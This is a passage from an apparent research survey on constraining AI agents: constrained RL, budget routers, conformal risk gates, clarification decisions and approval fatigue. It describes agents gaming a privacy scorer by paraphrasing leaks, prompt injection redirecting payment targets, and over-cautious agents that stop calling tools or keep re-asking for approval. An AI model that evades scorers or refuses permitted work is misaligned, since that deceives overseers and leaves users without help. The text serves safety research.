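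A wrong prediction can be worse than none if the software relies on it to approve an action. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script meant to delete leftover files from a project folder. The world model's prediction assumes that the setting for the folder's location is filled in, as it would be on the service where such scripts usually run. On the agent's machine the setting is empty, so the command predicted to be harmless deletes system files. Imgrund and colleagues also found that attackers could cause wrong predictions, with a success rate of up to 95% for some kinds of error.

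Some of these errors will persist however good the models become. No model can reliably predict how long every program will run, or the result of a process that depends on chance. A world model may also create a privacy risk because it keeps a history of the agent's actions. A password that the agent has deleted from the real system can remain in that history.

For actions on the office's own computers, running the command on a copy of the system is more reliable than asking a model to predict the result. If the copy has the same settings as the original, running a script there would show whether it deletes the wrong folder. A copy would help little with an email to the contractor, because the harm depends on what the contractor already knows and does next.

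## Training agents to stay within cost limits

Planning software doesn't change the language model, so the model may keep proposing plans that the software has to reject. Training can change what the model proposes. Most training methods start from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the goal is to maximize average task reward while keeping average cost within a budget.

### Adjusting the penalty

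For a policy π with average reward J<sub>r</sub>(π), average cost J<sub>c</sub>(π) and budget d, training can replace the limit with an adjustable penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi)-d\,\big]$$

To see why this works, suppose an opponent chooses the penalty weight λ to make the score as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers the score without limit. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than to set λ to zero, which leaves only the task reward. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within budget.

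In practice, training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, then measures the average cost Ĵ<sub>c</sub> over a batch of runs and updates the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. When there are several costs, each has its own λ. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), each λ rises while its cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

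Suppose the office allows an average scanning bill of $10 per run, λ starts at 0.10 units of reward per dollar, and η is 0.01. The last column shows whether a $1 scan that adds 0.14 to the task reward is still worth making.

| Stage | Average bill | λ afterwards | Net value of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not yet measured | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| First update | $16 | 0.10 + 0.01 × (16 − 10) = 0.16 | −0.02 |
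| Second update | $7 | 0.16 + 0.01 × (7 − 10) = 0.13 | 0.01 |

The first update makes the scan a bad bargain, and the second makes it worthwhile again.

### Why the penalty can overshoot

λ keeps rising while the average bill is above $10, even if the bill is already falling. λ therefore peaks when the bill reaches $10, and the bill continues to fall. Then λ drops, the agent starts scanning more, and the cycle can repeat.

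Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) use a small example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* to show that the cycles can grow. In the example's simplest form, one side changes x to raise the score xy, the other changes y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both sides move at once with a step size of α, each update multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so with α at 0.5 the distance triples in ten updates. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all updates approaches the solution, but developers usually deploy the last model that training produces.

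As a remedy, Li and colleagues predict where the policy and λ are heading and base each update on the prediction. In the xy example, a basic form of this method cuts the distance to about a third of its starting value in ten updates. They prove that the last policy approaches the best one if training can choose any probabilities for the possible responses. For a real neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

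### What an average limit allows

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used version of this training that adjusts λ by comparing the mean cost of a run with the limit. Suppose one agent has a cost of 1 in every run, and another has a cost of 0 in nine runs and 10 in the tenth. Both have a mean cost of 1, so with a limit of 1, both comply and λ stays the same.

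The best policy under an average limit may be a deliberate gamble of this kind. Say an agent can do a job carefully, with a reward of 6 and no cost, or hastily, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. With a limit of 1, it gets the most reward by being hasty in one run out of ten, for an average of 6.4. The two methods tie when λ is 0.4. Below that value the hasty method scores higher, and above it the careful method does, so no value of λ makes the one-in-ten mixture the only best policy. As λ moves back and forth around 0.4, training may stop at a policy that is always careful or always hasty.

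An average can also hide overspending on particular jobs. If the office allows $5 for one job and $50 for another, an agent that spends $10 and $45 meets the total but spends twice its limit on the first job. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of pooling and treat each budget separately in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*.

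The cost is measured on the training tasks. If every training folder has a backup, an agent can delete files freely without adding to the measured cost, and may do the same in an office without backups. λ normally stops changing when training ends, so nothing in the method corrects this later.

### Limiting the worst runs

To limit tail risk, training can replace average cost with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of runs:

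$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)-d\,\big]$$

For the agent with a cost of 10 in every tenth run, the CVaR over the worst 10% is 10. With a limit of 1, the bracket is now 9 instead of 0, so λ rises. The penalty also falls on different runs, which is easiest to see from another way of writing CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_q\Big\{\,q+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(C-q,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

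The best q is the value at risk. Runs that cost less than q add nothing to the expectation, and each unit of cost above q is multiplied by 1/α, which is ten when α is 10%. In the example of the careful and hasty methods, the agent is now allowed to use the hasty method in one run out of 100 instead of one out of ten.

This makes training noisier. With 100 runs per update and α at 5%, the penalty depends on only five of them.

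### Safe RLHF and its successors

Researchers used this kind of training on simulated control tasks before they applied it to chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgments are used to train a reward model r, and the harmfulness judgments are used to train a cost model c.

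Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set out the method. The cost model assumes that the chance of people judging response A more harmful than response B is

$$P(A\text{ more harmful than }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[c(A)-c(B)]}}$$

A response whose cost is 1 higher than another's is judged the more costly of the two 73% of the time, and one whose cost is 3 higher, 95% of the time. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so the developer also needs a way to decide which responses count as having zero cost.

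Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Du and colleagues explain that this limit is hard to enforce with a neural network because it applies to every possible response, so Safe RLHF and many later methods limit the average cost instead. The chatbot then trains on r − λc, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. This penalty also makes λ easier to choose. If the original model in the earlier example was hasty half the time and β is 1, the share of hasty runs falls smoothly as λ rises and reaches one in ten at a λ of about 0.62.

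In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that when λ times the cost c is subtracted from the reward r, the average cost of the best policy never increases as λ rises. This lets them find λ by binary search on a small set of prompts, without retraining the model. The system then generates several responses and picks the one with the highest r − λc. This method performed nearly as well as some methods that retrain the model, but the chosen λ may be wrong if users' requests differ from the prompts used in the search.

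Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the chatbot. Du and colleagues reduce these three models to two by learning directly from the comparisons, which saves memory. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids adjusting λ by using a fixed penalty that applies only to the part of the average cost above the limit. In the earlier example, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy under any fixed weight above 0.4 would be hasty in exactly one run out of ten. The fixed penalty removes the cycles, but the best policy can still be hasty in some runs because the limit still applies to the average. Chittepu and colleagues point to two other successors that go further. One requires high confidence that the limit holds, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

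### From single responses to tool use

Most of these methods score a complete response, but an agent may leak information many calls after reading it, so training has to identify which earlier step to change. The cost may also depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a backup exists. Methods are still commonly tested on single responses. For example, an experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its reward and cost scores from the Safe RLHF models.

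*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence that chatbot safety training doesn't carry over to tool use. Four models that had already gone through safety training still behaved unsafely when they had tools. The researchers trained them further, using separate safety and helpfulness scores from another language model. When they then trained the models for helpfulness, 84% of the gain in safety remained. The tasks also show that refusing can be unsafe. An agent that handles emergency calls may be making one of the least safe choices available if it refuses to send firefighters.

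### Paying for a stronger model only when needed

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) minimises spending subject to a limit on errors, the reverse of the usual problem. In each round, a small model (LLaMA-2-7B or LLaMA-3.2-3B) generates reasoning and an answer, and GPT-4o evaluates the answer and provides a correction if needed. This costs little because most of GPT-4o's tokens are input, which providers charge less for than output. A small neural network then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, with a maximum of four rounds.

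When the network is unsure, the system follows every option whose probability is above a threshold, so it can return a set of answers. Its coverage is the share of questions for which the set contains the right answer, or for which no sequence of choices could have produced the right answer. Training adjusts the network and the threshold together to meet a target coverage. The table gives the total cost of answering 200 test questions with a target coverage of 90%. HotpotQA questions require several facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

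| Questions and small model | Fixed rules based on uncertainty | Cheapest version with the threshold set separately | Joint training | Saving from joint training over separate setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 9.2 cents | 7.5 cents | 6.6 cents | 12% |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.0 cents | 8.0 cents | 7.1 cents | 12% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 17.0 cents | 19.1 cents | 7.9 cents | 58% |
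| MMLU, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 16.1 cents | 11.8 cents | 10.8 cents | 8% |

Si and colleagues report a saving of up to 30%, but it depends on the setting. With LLaMA-2-7B and a target of 80% on HotpotQA, joint training and the fixed rules both cost 4.64 cents.

Coverage is easier to achieve than accuracy because the sets contained 2.1 to 3.2 answers on average, and questions the system could never have answered count as covered. An agent that has to delete one of two files can't act on a set that contains both.

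### A budget for a whole session

*SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) trains a router that chooses between a small and a large Llama model at each turn of a four-turn conversation. The large model costs ten times as much per token. A router that handles each question separately may spend its whole budget on easy early questions, so SeqRoute includes the remaining budget in the router's state. Xu and colleagues consider the usual method of updating λ too unstable, especially when training on recorded data. They instead penalize the router 5 points for running out of money, compared with the 0 to 1 point each answer earns for quality.

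They started from 10,000 user queries, simulated conversations with both models, and replayed them under five hypothetical budgets to show when the money would have run out. This gave 2.38 million training steps. Their training method deliberately underestimates the value of choices that seldom appear in the data, such as using the large model when little money is left. After training, an operator can still reduce the router's spending by subtracting λ times each choice's price from its value. The table shows results for a budget of 5,000 cost units.

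| Router | Average cost | Sessions that ran out | Turns using the large model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 914 | 0.1% | 0% | −2.94 |
| Large model only if the money left per turn covers it | 3,837 | 0.1% | 57.4% | −2.94 |
| Imitation of recorded choices | 3,482 | 31.8% | 47.6% | −3.65 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0 | 3,275 | 24.3% | 39.3% | −3.44 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0.0001 | 1,400 | 7.2% | 5.6% | −3.10 |
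| SeqRoute, λ = 0.0005 | 921 | 0.3% | 0.1% | −2.95 |

SeqRoute did better than imitation, and access to the balance helped. Without it, 34.1% of sessions ran out of money at a λ of zero. But SeqRoute had to nearly stop using the large model before it nearly stopped running out of money. The simple rule in the second row used the large model on more than half of all turns and hardly ever ran out. Xu and colleagues object that the rule cost about four times as much as the cheapest version of SeqRoute. That matters only if the office wants to save money rather than get the most help from a budget it has already set aside.

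Replaying the data under several budgets had mixed results too. It reduced the share of sessions that ran out of budget from 83.3% to 79.4% with the tightest budget in this comparison, 1,500 units, but raised it from 18.5% to 24.3% with 5,000 units.

### Budgets that change from task to task

An office may want to give its agent $2 for one job and $20 for the next without training two agents. Lamb and colleagues trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 on a range of budgets and told the agent at every turn how much of its budget was left. Most of the training used AppWorld, in which agents write short programs to operate simulated apps. They trained separate agents for limits on steps, generated tokens and app calls.

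The researchers compared eleven training objectives. The table below shows four of the ten that account for the budget. The last column is the average shortfall from the best objective at each budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

| Objective | Reward within budget | Reward for a success over budget | Reward for a failure over budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
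| Stop the run at the budget | 1 for success, 0 for failure | Run stops first | Run stops first | 7.56 |
| Gate | 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 for success, 0 for failure | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual | 1 for success, 0 for failure | Between 0 and 1 | Between −1 and 0 | 2.92 |

Dual is closest to the CMDP method. One of its two penalties is a learned λ that depends on how often the agent overspends at that budget, and the other grows with the amount overspent. Dual had the smallest shortfall, but its lead over Gate is too small to mean much because each setting used a single random seed.

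Gate did better than stopping the run, probably because the agent can learn from what happens after it passes the limit. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. Whether staying within budget matters more than solving tasks depends on the job. If software cuts off an office agent halfway through a set of related changes, the files may end up worse than before, so staying within budget without being cut off is valuable in itself.

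Training worked much better than simply stating the budget. With 36 steps allowed, the untrained models solved only 37% (9 billion parameters) and 19% (4 billion) of tasks within budget. Three of the budget-trained agents learned to economise by making more calls per step when they had fewer steps, with about 1.9 calls per step when they had ten steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only for task success made about one call per step at every budget. The improvement carried over to budgets the agents had not seen, harder AppWorld tasks and a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. No training objective always kept agents within budget, and no agent had to respect two kinds of limit at once.

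### Training with privacy and irreversibility costs

Work on the other two harms has mostly used rewards and examples without setting a budget. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for including the details a task needs and penalises it for including details it should withhold. This reduced leakage on PrivacyLens while maintaining or improving helpfulness, whereas prompting models to reason about privacy often made them less helpful. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) train agents in a simulated environment to recognise malicious or sensitive requests and tool outputs. They report better resistance to attacks with little loss of usefulness.

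*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on human judgement. In 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs of agent responses, 599 people marked what each response leaked or left out and which response they preferred. During training, a language model compares the agent's new responses in pairs, using the annotations for the same task. It scores each pair in both orders, because such models can favour a response for its position. The reward combines leaks and omissions in a single preference, so an office couldn't use it to set a separate limit on leaks.

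*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools. Each tool's label shows whether it only computes, reads, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Before taking an irreversible action, the agent has to propose it and wait for the user to confirm. Software replays the agent's calls and checks them against the labels, so no language model has to judge them.

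Before training, the model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on the main test. Training on good examples raised its task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with new tools. But the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to new tools, because the model had linked it to particular tool names. Showing the model the labels helped only a little.

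Kovalenko and Redchych also tried penalising bad actions at the point where the agent would take them. This did no better than further training on good examples alone. They used small models and fixed examples, so their result doesn't show that a cost with an adjustable λ would fail in live training. None of these privacy and irreversibility studies appears to have tried that.

### When the agent learns to satisfy the scorer

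Training against a faulty cost signal can make an agent better at avoiding detection. Suppose a privacy scorer catches every customer record that the agent copies word for word but only one in ten that it paraphrases. With a limit of one measured leak per 100 runs, the agent could leak ten paraphrased records in those runs and still comply on average. Raising λ strengthens the incentive to paraphrase, because the average penalty is λ for a copied record but only 0.1λ for a paraphrased one.

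An agent can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot in the scoring, but not random errors. *SENTINEL* (2026) warns that training on a fixed set of unsuitable tasks can similarly encourage tricks that exploit quirks of the reward or the environment. Tamber and colleagues criticise earlier privacy training for such a blind spot, because its scorers check whether items from a prepared list appear in the output, and the list can't cover everything a recipient might infer.

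A scorer can also train an agent to do too little. Kovalenko and Redchych found that standard refusals in public training data taught a small model to avoid calling tools at all. Its accuracy on one part of a general tool-use test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its scores in their own simulated office still looked perfect. Removing the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8%. An agent that never acts would meet any limit on leaks or deletions, so developers need to test outside the training environment whether an agent is still useful.

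One remedy is to give the judge human annotations, as Tamber and colleagues do. They report that this makes judges more reliable and that agents trained this way match human privacy norms better. But people had to annotate every training task, and pairs of annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a response leaked private information. The annotators also saw the two responses without the agent's full history, so they could overlook a necessary detail that both omitted. A reward based on such judgements may be too lenient towards agents that say too little.

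Replaying actions, as in EffectWorld, avoids the judge's blind spots but depends on correct labels. If a deletion is labeled correctable when the only backup is on the same disk, an agent that makes the deletion will still pass every check. *SENTINEL* proposes creating training tasks from the agent's own failures, which should make fixed tricks less useful, but it can only start from detected failures.

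Safe RLHF already includes another partial safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Chittepu and colleagues note that this penalty helps prevent a model from over-optimising an imperfect reward. It slows the model's search for loopholes but doesn't remove them, and it offers little protection if the original model already paraphrases customer records. The office could also have people check a sample of the runs that the scorer passed, since any leaks by an agent trained to satisfy the scorer would be in those runs.

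## Deciding when to stop or ask a person

Even a well-trained agent with good planning software will sometimes be unsure what an action will do. It can then look for more information, ask someone, or stop and hand the job over. These are also actions, and each has a drawback. A search uses tokens and time, a question takes up someone's attention, and stopping leaves work undone.

### When a question is worth asking

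A simple rule is to ask when the expected harm that the answer would prevent exceeds the delay and effort of asking:

$$p_{\text{wrong}}\times p_{\text{caught}}\times H>c$$

Here p<sub>wrong</sub> is the probability that the planned action is a mistake, p<sub>caught</sub> is the probability that the person notices the mistake, H is the harm the mistake would do, and c is the burden of asking the question.

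Suppose the office agent is about to delete a file that has a 2% chance of being the only copy of a contract, and losing the contract would cost $5,000. The manager would recognise the contract 90% of the time, and interrupting them costs $15. Asking is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000, or $90. It would not be worthwhile if the chance that the file is the only copy were below about 0.33%.

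The agent should also compare asking a person with its other options. Suppose it costs $30 to leave the file for someone else to handle, and a $2 search of the office's contract register would identify 80% of such contracts.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Delete the file now | $100 |
| Leave the file alone | $30 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | $15 + 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $25 |
| Search, then delete if nothing turns up | $2 + 0.02 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $22 |
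| Search, then ask if nothing turns up | About $19 |

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of this calculation. If b is what the agent believes about the user's wishes and V(b) is the expected value of its best action given that belief, the value of asking question q is

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

where b<sub>y</sub> is the agent's belief after hearing answer y. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and acts if no question is worth more than it costs. The idea is much older than LLMs, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

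In the version by Dong and colleagues, a language model estimates how likely each possible intention is, generates possible answers to a question, and re-estimates the likelihoods given each answer. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the stakes themselves, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. An office agent would have to estimate how much harm a lost contract or a leaked record would do.

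Asking a question is less valuable when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. An agent could reasonably rename a folder without asking, but not delete the only copy of a file.

An office can also limit how much of people's attention an agent uses. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits the agent's interruptions and penalizes questions that are hard to read or unlikely to produce a useful answer.

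### Cautious and quick planners

An agent that can't see everything also has to decide how far ahead to commit. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) compares two approaches. A cautious planner relies only on what it has observed, so it plans a few steps, looks at the result and plans again. A quick planner fills the gaps with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal and replans if an action fails.

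In one set of 100 problems, the agent had to reach a coin in a building with nine rooms without knowing which rooms were connected. In another, it had to find a household object and move it to a different room. Cautious and quick planners solved similar numbers of problems. On the coin problems, cautious planners had far fewer failed attempts but made more calls to the model. When the prompt included accurate statistics about the layout, such as one room lying west of another 83% of the time, quick planners needed about 40% fewer calls than cautious ones. Without such statistics, the difference was small.

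Caution didn't always reduce failures. In some versions, the model wrote a formal description of the problem for a conventional planning program to solve. On the household tasks, the cautious form of this method had more failed attempts than the quick form.

Some quick planners also treated the statistics almost as facts, which did little damage because the statistics were correct in these tests. An office agent might make the same mistake if it learned that most files over seven years old are no longer used, and delete all of them.

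The simulator rejected impossible moves and left everything unchanged, so a failed attempt led to little more than another call, but an office's file system would carry out a mistaken deletion. This difference also limits a compromise that Huang and colleagues tried, which starts with quick planning and becomes cautious after a set number of failures. It generally reduced failures while keeping the number of calls low, but when an agent is deleting files, the first failure may already do serious damage. They recommend caution when failures are seriously harmful or irreversible, although they have not tested that advice outside the two simulations.

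### Setting a threshold from past runs

Software outside the agent can also determine when to stop it. Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety, for instance, compares each step with a budget that its designers chose. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the stopping point from past runs. Its method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), uses conformal risk control, a statistical technique that chooses a setting from past data so that the average loss on new cases stays below a stated limit.

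It works as follows:

1. Before each tool call, a scorer rates the proposal from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier.
2. If the score is above a threshold λ, the software stops the run and hands it to a person or a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system). Otherwise the call goes ahead.
3. A ledger checks all the actions carried out so far for listed kinds of harm. The run's loss is 1 if any has occurred and 0 if none has. Repairing the damage later doesn't change a 1 back to 0.
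4. The software replays n past runs at each possible threshold and picks the highest one that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_\lambda(Z_i)}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

L<sub>λ</sub>(Z<sub>i</sub>) is the loss that past run Z<sub>i</sub> would have had with threshold λ, and α is the risk budget. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next run as harmful, which compensates for the limited sample.

With 492 past runs and a budget of 5%, at most 23 of those runs may contain harm before the stopping point, because a 24th would bring the fraction to 25/493, or 5.07%. The budget can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past runs, so an office that wanted a limit of 0.1% would need at least 999.

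The guarantee assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new model, a new set of tools or an attacker who changes tactics could break this assumption. Even if it holds, the 5% is an average over possible sets of past runs as well as over future ones, so the rate in a particular month may exceed it. The loss is also the same whether a run leaks one record or a thousand.

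### A leak that no single action reveals

Yu and colleagues use a ledger for the whole run because, as in the PrivacyBench pilot, a leak can build up over several actions that each look harmless. In their example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation.

A reviewer who correctly labels the email as harmful can still miss the problem by measuring harmful actions as a share of all actions. Suppose every run has 40 actions and 30% of runs end in such a leak. Only 0.75% of all actions are then harmful, so the agent looks safe under a 5% limit.

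The same thing happened on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. A gate set to limit the share of harmful steps kept that share at 2.7% to 4.4%, but 13.3% to 22.5% of runs contained harm. In three of the four settings, this rate was the same as with no gate. This gate also received only the current proposal, so the missing history may explain some of the failure.

### Choosing what the scorer sees

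The scorer needs enough history to detect the leak, but unrelated history can make its score less accurate. Yu and colleagues therefore also propose G-CARB, which selects the relevant records. It links earlier actions to later ones when they share an identifier or a piece of text. If a chain runs from a private source to a proposed external message, the scorer receives only that chain, though the ledger still covers every action. In the example, the chain consists of the certificate, the note and the email.

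The scorer adds up fixed points and makes no further calls to a language model. An upload to an outside server starts at 0.37. A private record in the evidence raises the score to 0.63 if no chain links it to the upload, and to 0.99 if one does. At a threshold of 0.58, an unrelated private record would be enough to stop a harmless upload.

Yu and colleagues replayed 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They repeatedly split the runs at random, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. As a control, they gave the scorer as many earlier records as G-CARB would have selected, but chose them at random. The random records did about as well as G-CARB. The first three columns of results are for the random records, and the last shows how many more tasks the agent finished with G-CARB than with a scorer that saw the full history.

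| Model and budget | Runs with harm | Runs stopped | Tasks finished before any stop | G-CARB's gain over full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3, 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3, 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% | 8.1 points |

Harm stayed within the budget on average, but the agents got much less done. Qwen2.5 finished 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 16.8% with a 5% budget. Qwen3 met the same budget by doing almost nothing.

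The result for random records suggests that the gain came from showing the scorer less, since leaving out almost any private record tends to lower the score. Choosing the right records did matter in a test that Yu and colleagues built for the purpose, with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. All the methods stopped every leak, but G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while using the full history stopped a third and using random records stopped two-thirds. In a related test, the researchers removed both the recorded links and the matching text, and every leak got through.

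The ledger has a similar weakness. It detects private data by searching for an exact marker, so it may miss data that the agent leaks in paraphrase. Nobody has independently checked its entries. If it misses half of all leaks, a 5% limit on recorded leaks allows an actual leak rate of 10%.

Replaying past runs is also valid only if the gate does nothing until it stops the run. A gate that warns the agent or prompts it for another proposal changes what the agent does next, so the recordings no longer show what would have happened.

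### Separate limits for recipients and message text

A single limit for a whole tool call can hide failures in the call's most important part. Suppose an agent is paying an invoice that arrived by email. The email may properly influence the wording of the agent's reply, but hidden text in it should never change the account that receives the money.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the arguments of each call by role. The "target" role covers where an action goes, such as a recipient or a payment account. Other roles include credentials, commands and content, such as message text. A score measures how much more closely an argument resembles untrusted material than it resembles the user's request. Each role has its own risk budget, and the software applies the same formula as CARB to past arguments in that role to set the role's threshold. If a score exceeds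 the threshold, the software restores a trusted value for that argument or blocks it.

Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in these tests. A 1% limit on failures across all arguments would therefore let attackers alter about 8% of targets if every failure involved a target. The results in the table are averages over six models, from replays of recorded attacks.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Tasks finished, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks finished, restoring trusted values | Harmless arguments changed or blocked |
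|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One calibrated limit for all arguments | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Imitation of PACT, which tracks the source of each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Calibrated limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate limits stopped every attack but interfered with nearly a third of harmless arguments. The researchers also tested cases where they removed the attacker's exact wording from the text that the scorer compares. Resetting the thresholds for these cases kept altered targets at 0.04% but interfered with 84% of harmless arguments.

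A 1% limit also requires at least 99 past examples for each role, but no calibration set had more than 22 for credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the limit applies only to the three roles combined.

The method protects argument values but not the choice of tool or the order of calls. It also allows leaks through low-risk arguments. In the office task, the customer's payment history is in the text of a message to the correct recipient, so a strict limit on targets would not stop the leak.

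### Stopping without abandoning the job

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an agent that pauses should say what is missing and offer a way to continue, which they call informed abstention. If a manager says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If it can't confirm that an earlier action worked, it should run one limited check and hand over if the result is still unclear. If nobody has approved a binding step, it should describe the exact step and ask for approval.

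The study compared three arrangements: no pausing policy, a policy written in the prompt, and software that checks each tool call before the call runs. A separate model judged whether the user had given approval. The first figure in each cell is the share of 120 hazardous cases that the agent or software stopped, and the second is the share of 24 properly authorised tasks that the agent carried out.

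| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

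With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorised tasks and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Software checks stopped more hazards than the prompted policy did and let most of the authorised work continue. The results for authorised tasks are rough because each task counts for about four percentage points, and the scenarios covered only staff records and computer infrastructure. The scenarios were also simulated, so no real person had to read the requests for approval.

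### How closely people read approval requests

People who receive many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Approval fatigue could seriously weaken the methods that ask most often, such as PrivacyFlow with GPT-5.4 or the session guard for irreversible actions.

The largest measurement of how often people reject dangerous permission requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks permission before running commands. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50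 or more requests.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking about the contract is no longer worthwhile. Asking costs $15 and leaves an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.864 × $5,000, or about $86. The total of about $101 is slightly more than the $100 expected loss from deleting the file without asking.

Anthropic used the study to support its own product, auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. This figure covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files, because they were working in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose.

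Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make the command's effect clear.

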